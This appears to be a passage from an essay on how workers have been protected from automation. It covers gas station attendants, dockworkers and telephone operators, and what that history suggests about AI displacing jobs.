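Petrol attendants have had the longest protection, though they have never had much power to strike. New Jersey banned self-service in 1949, officially because of the fire risk, and by some accounts because station owners wanted to stop a rival from undercutting them. The ban has lasted partly because many drivers like staying in the car and partly because it costs each of them little. If an attendant earns $18 an hour and serves 15 cars an hour that take 12 gallons each, her wage adds ten cents to the price of a gallon, or $50 a year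 for someone who buys 500 gallons.

Oregon ended its ban on self-service gas in 2023, when many stations couldn't find enough attendants. Most stations in its more populous counties must still staff at least half their pumps.

### Why delay was possible

The dockworkers could bargain because ships bound for the West Coast had to use one of its ports, and one union covered them all. London's dockers did not have this bargaining power. As containers moved trade to newer ports, the port districts of East London lost about 150,000 jobs between 1966 and 1976, roughly a fifth of all jobs in the area. Most office workers are in a similar position to London's dockers, since a customer can buy bookkeeping or translation over the internet from a firm that has no agreement with any union. A union would have to organise nearly every supplier in the world to have the bargaining power the West Coast dockworkers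 had.

A strike also gives workers bargaining power only if it is expensive for the employer. Suppose a port loses $2 million a day when its workers walk out, and expects a strike to last 30 days. It should be willing to pay up to $60 million to avoid one. If AI can do 90% of the strikers' work, the strike costs the port only $6 million, and the most that workers can win falls to that amount. In 1960, employers needed the union's cooperation to reorganise the docks and still needed dockworkers afterwards. A company that can switch on a finished AI system needs neither, though few companies are in that position yet. Workers would therefore do better to sign such agreements early, with terms that last long after strikes would stop being effective.

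The third condition was that employers had money to share. Shipping companies bargained together, so none could use its savings to undercut the others while the agreement lasted. If AI makes a service cheap and many firms compete to sell it, most of the savings go to customers, leaving little profit for a union to claim from any one employer. The AI companies may make large profits, but a bookkeeper doesn't work for them, so she can't strike for a share and would need a tax to get one.

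Bans on self-service petrol, such as New Jersey's, depend on voters rather than strikes, so they could keep working however good the machines became, as long as rulers still obeyed elections. But New Jersey's law protects a small occupation at a price drivers barely notice. If every occupation had the same protection, voters would see the costs in the price of almost everything they bought.

### Did displaced workers find new work?

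People have often feared that machines would cause mass unemployment, but so far the economy has created other work. Some of the best evidence comes from telephone operators. In the early 1900s, connecting calls by hand was among the most common jobs for American women. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T replaced operators with mechanical switches in more than half of the national telephone network.

Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, compare cities that switched to mechanical telephone exchanges at different times. The machines eliminated most telephone operator jobs, but young women who reached working age afterwards were just as likely to have a job as before. They took office jobs or less skilled service jobs, some of which were new kinds of work. But ten years after the switch, women who had been operators when it happened were more likely than similar women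 to be in lower-paying occupations or out of work.

This is good evidence against the idea that automation must leave a generation without work. It's also a reason for agreements like the dockworkers', which protected the people already in the job. But a contract that covered only existing staff would not help graduates who can't get hired, and they might be among the people AI affects first. In the American payroll data discussed at the start, young workers in exposed occupations lost ground while experienced workers did not, the reverse of what happened to the operators.

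A successful adjustment can also take a long time. Frey answers people who say that all this has happened before by pointing to the terrible hardship in England between 1780 and 1840. "If this is 'just' another Industrial Revolution," he thought, "alarm bells should be ringing", according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review's *The Technology Trap*. By the economic historian Robert Allen's estimate, output per worker rose by 46% in those sixty years and real wages by only 12%, so someone who lost a trade in 1790 probably died before wages caught up.

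The comparison with earlier machines would fail altogether only if AI could also do the jobs that displaced workers would move into, leaving them nowhere to go. A telephone switch could connect a call but couldn't type a letter or serve a meal, so the women it replaced could do those jobs instead. AI could still leave many people without work if it could do only some of the new jobs. Suppose each wave of automation creates as many jobs as it destroys, but AI can do a fifth of the new ones from the start. If 100 people lost their jobs in five such waves in a row, only about 33 would still have work.

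The speed of the change matters too. Inventors had an automatic telephone switch by the 1890s, but AT&T's Bell System didn't close its last manual exchange until 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross add in *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers* that many young women left paid work anyway as they grew older and married, so a city could shed many of its operators without each of them needing another job. If AI took over the work of accountants or programmers within a few years, it would displace people who had expected to work for decades more.

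Neither condition clearly holds yet. AI is far more general than a telephone switch, but total employment has held up, and firms still take time to reorganise their work around AI. Four centuries of experience support the expectation that the old pattern will continue, but all of that experience is with machines that offered no cheaper substitute for most human abilities.

Earlier workers also kept their political leverage while their trades disappeared. Britain legalised trade unions and extended the vote to most working men during the nineteenth century, when its factories, army and treasury needed more people than ever. The cloth finishers' descendants could demand better pay and schooling from employers and governments that depended on them. If AI removed that dependence, displaced workers might find other work too late, or on terms they had little power to change.
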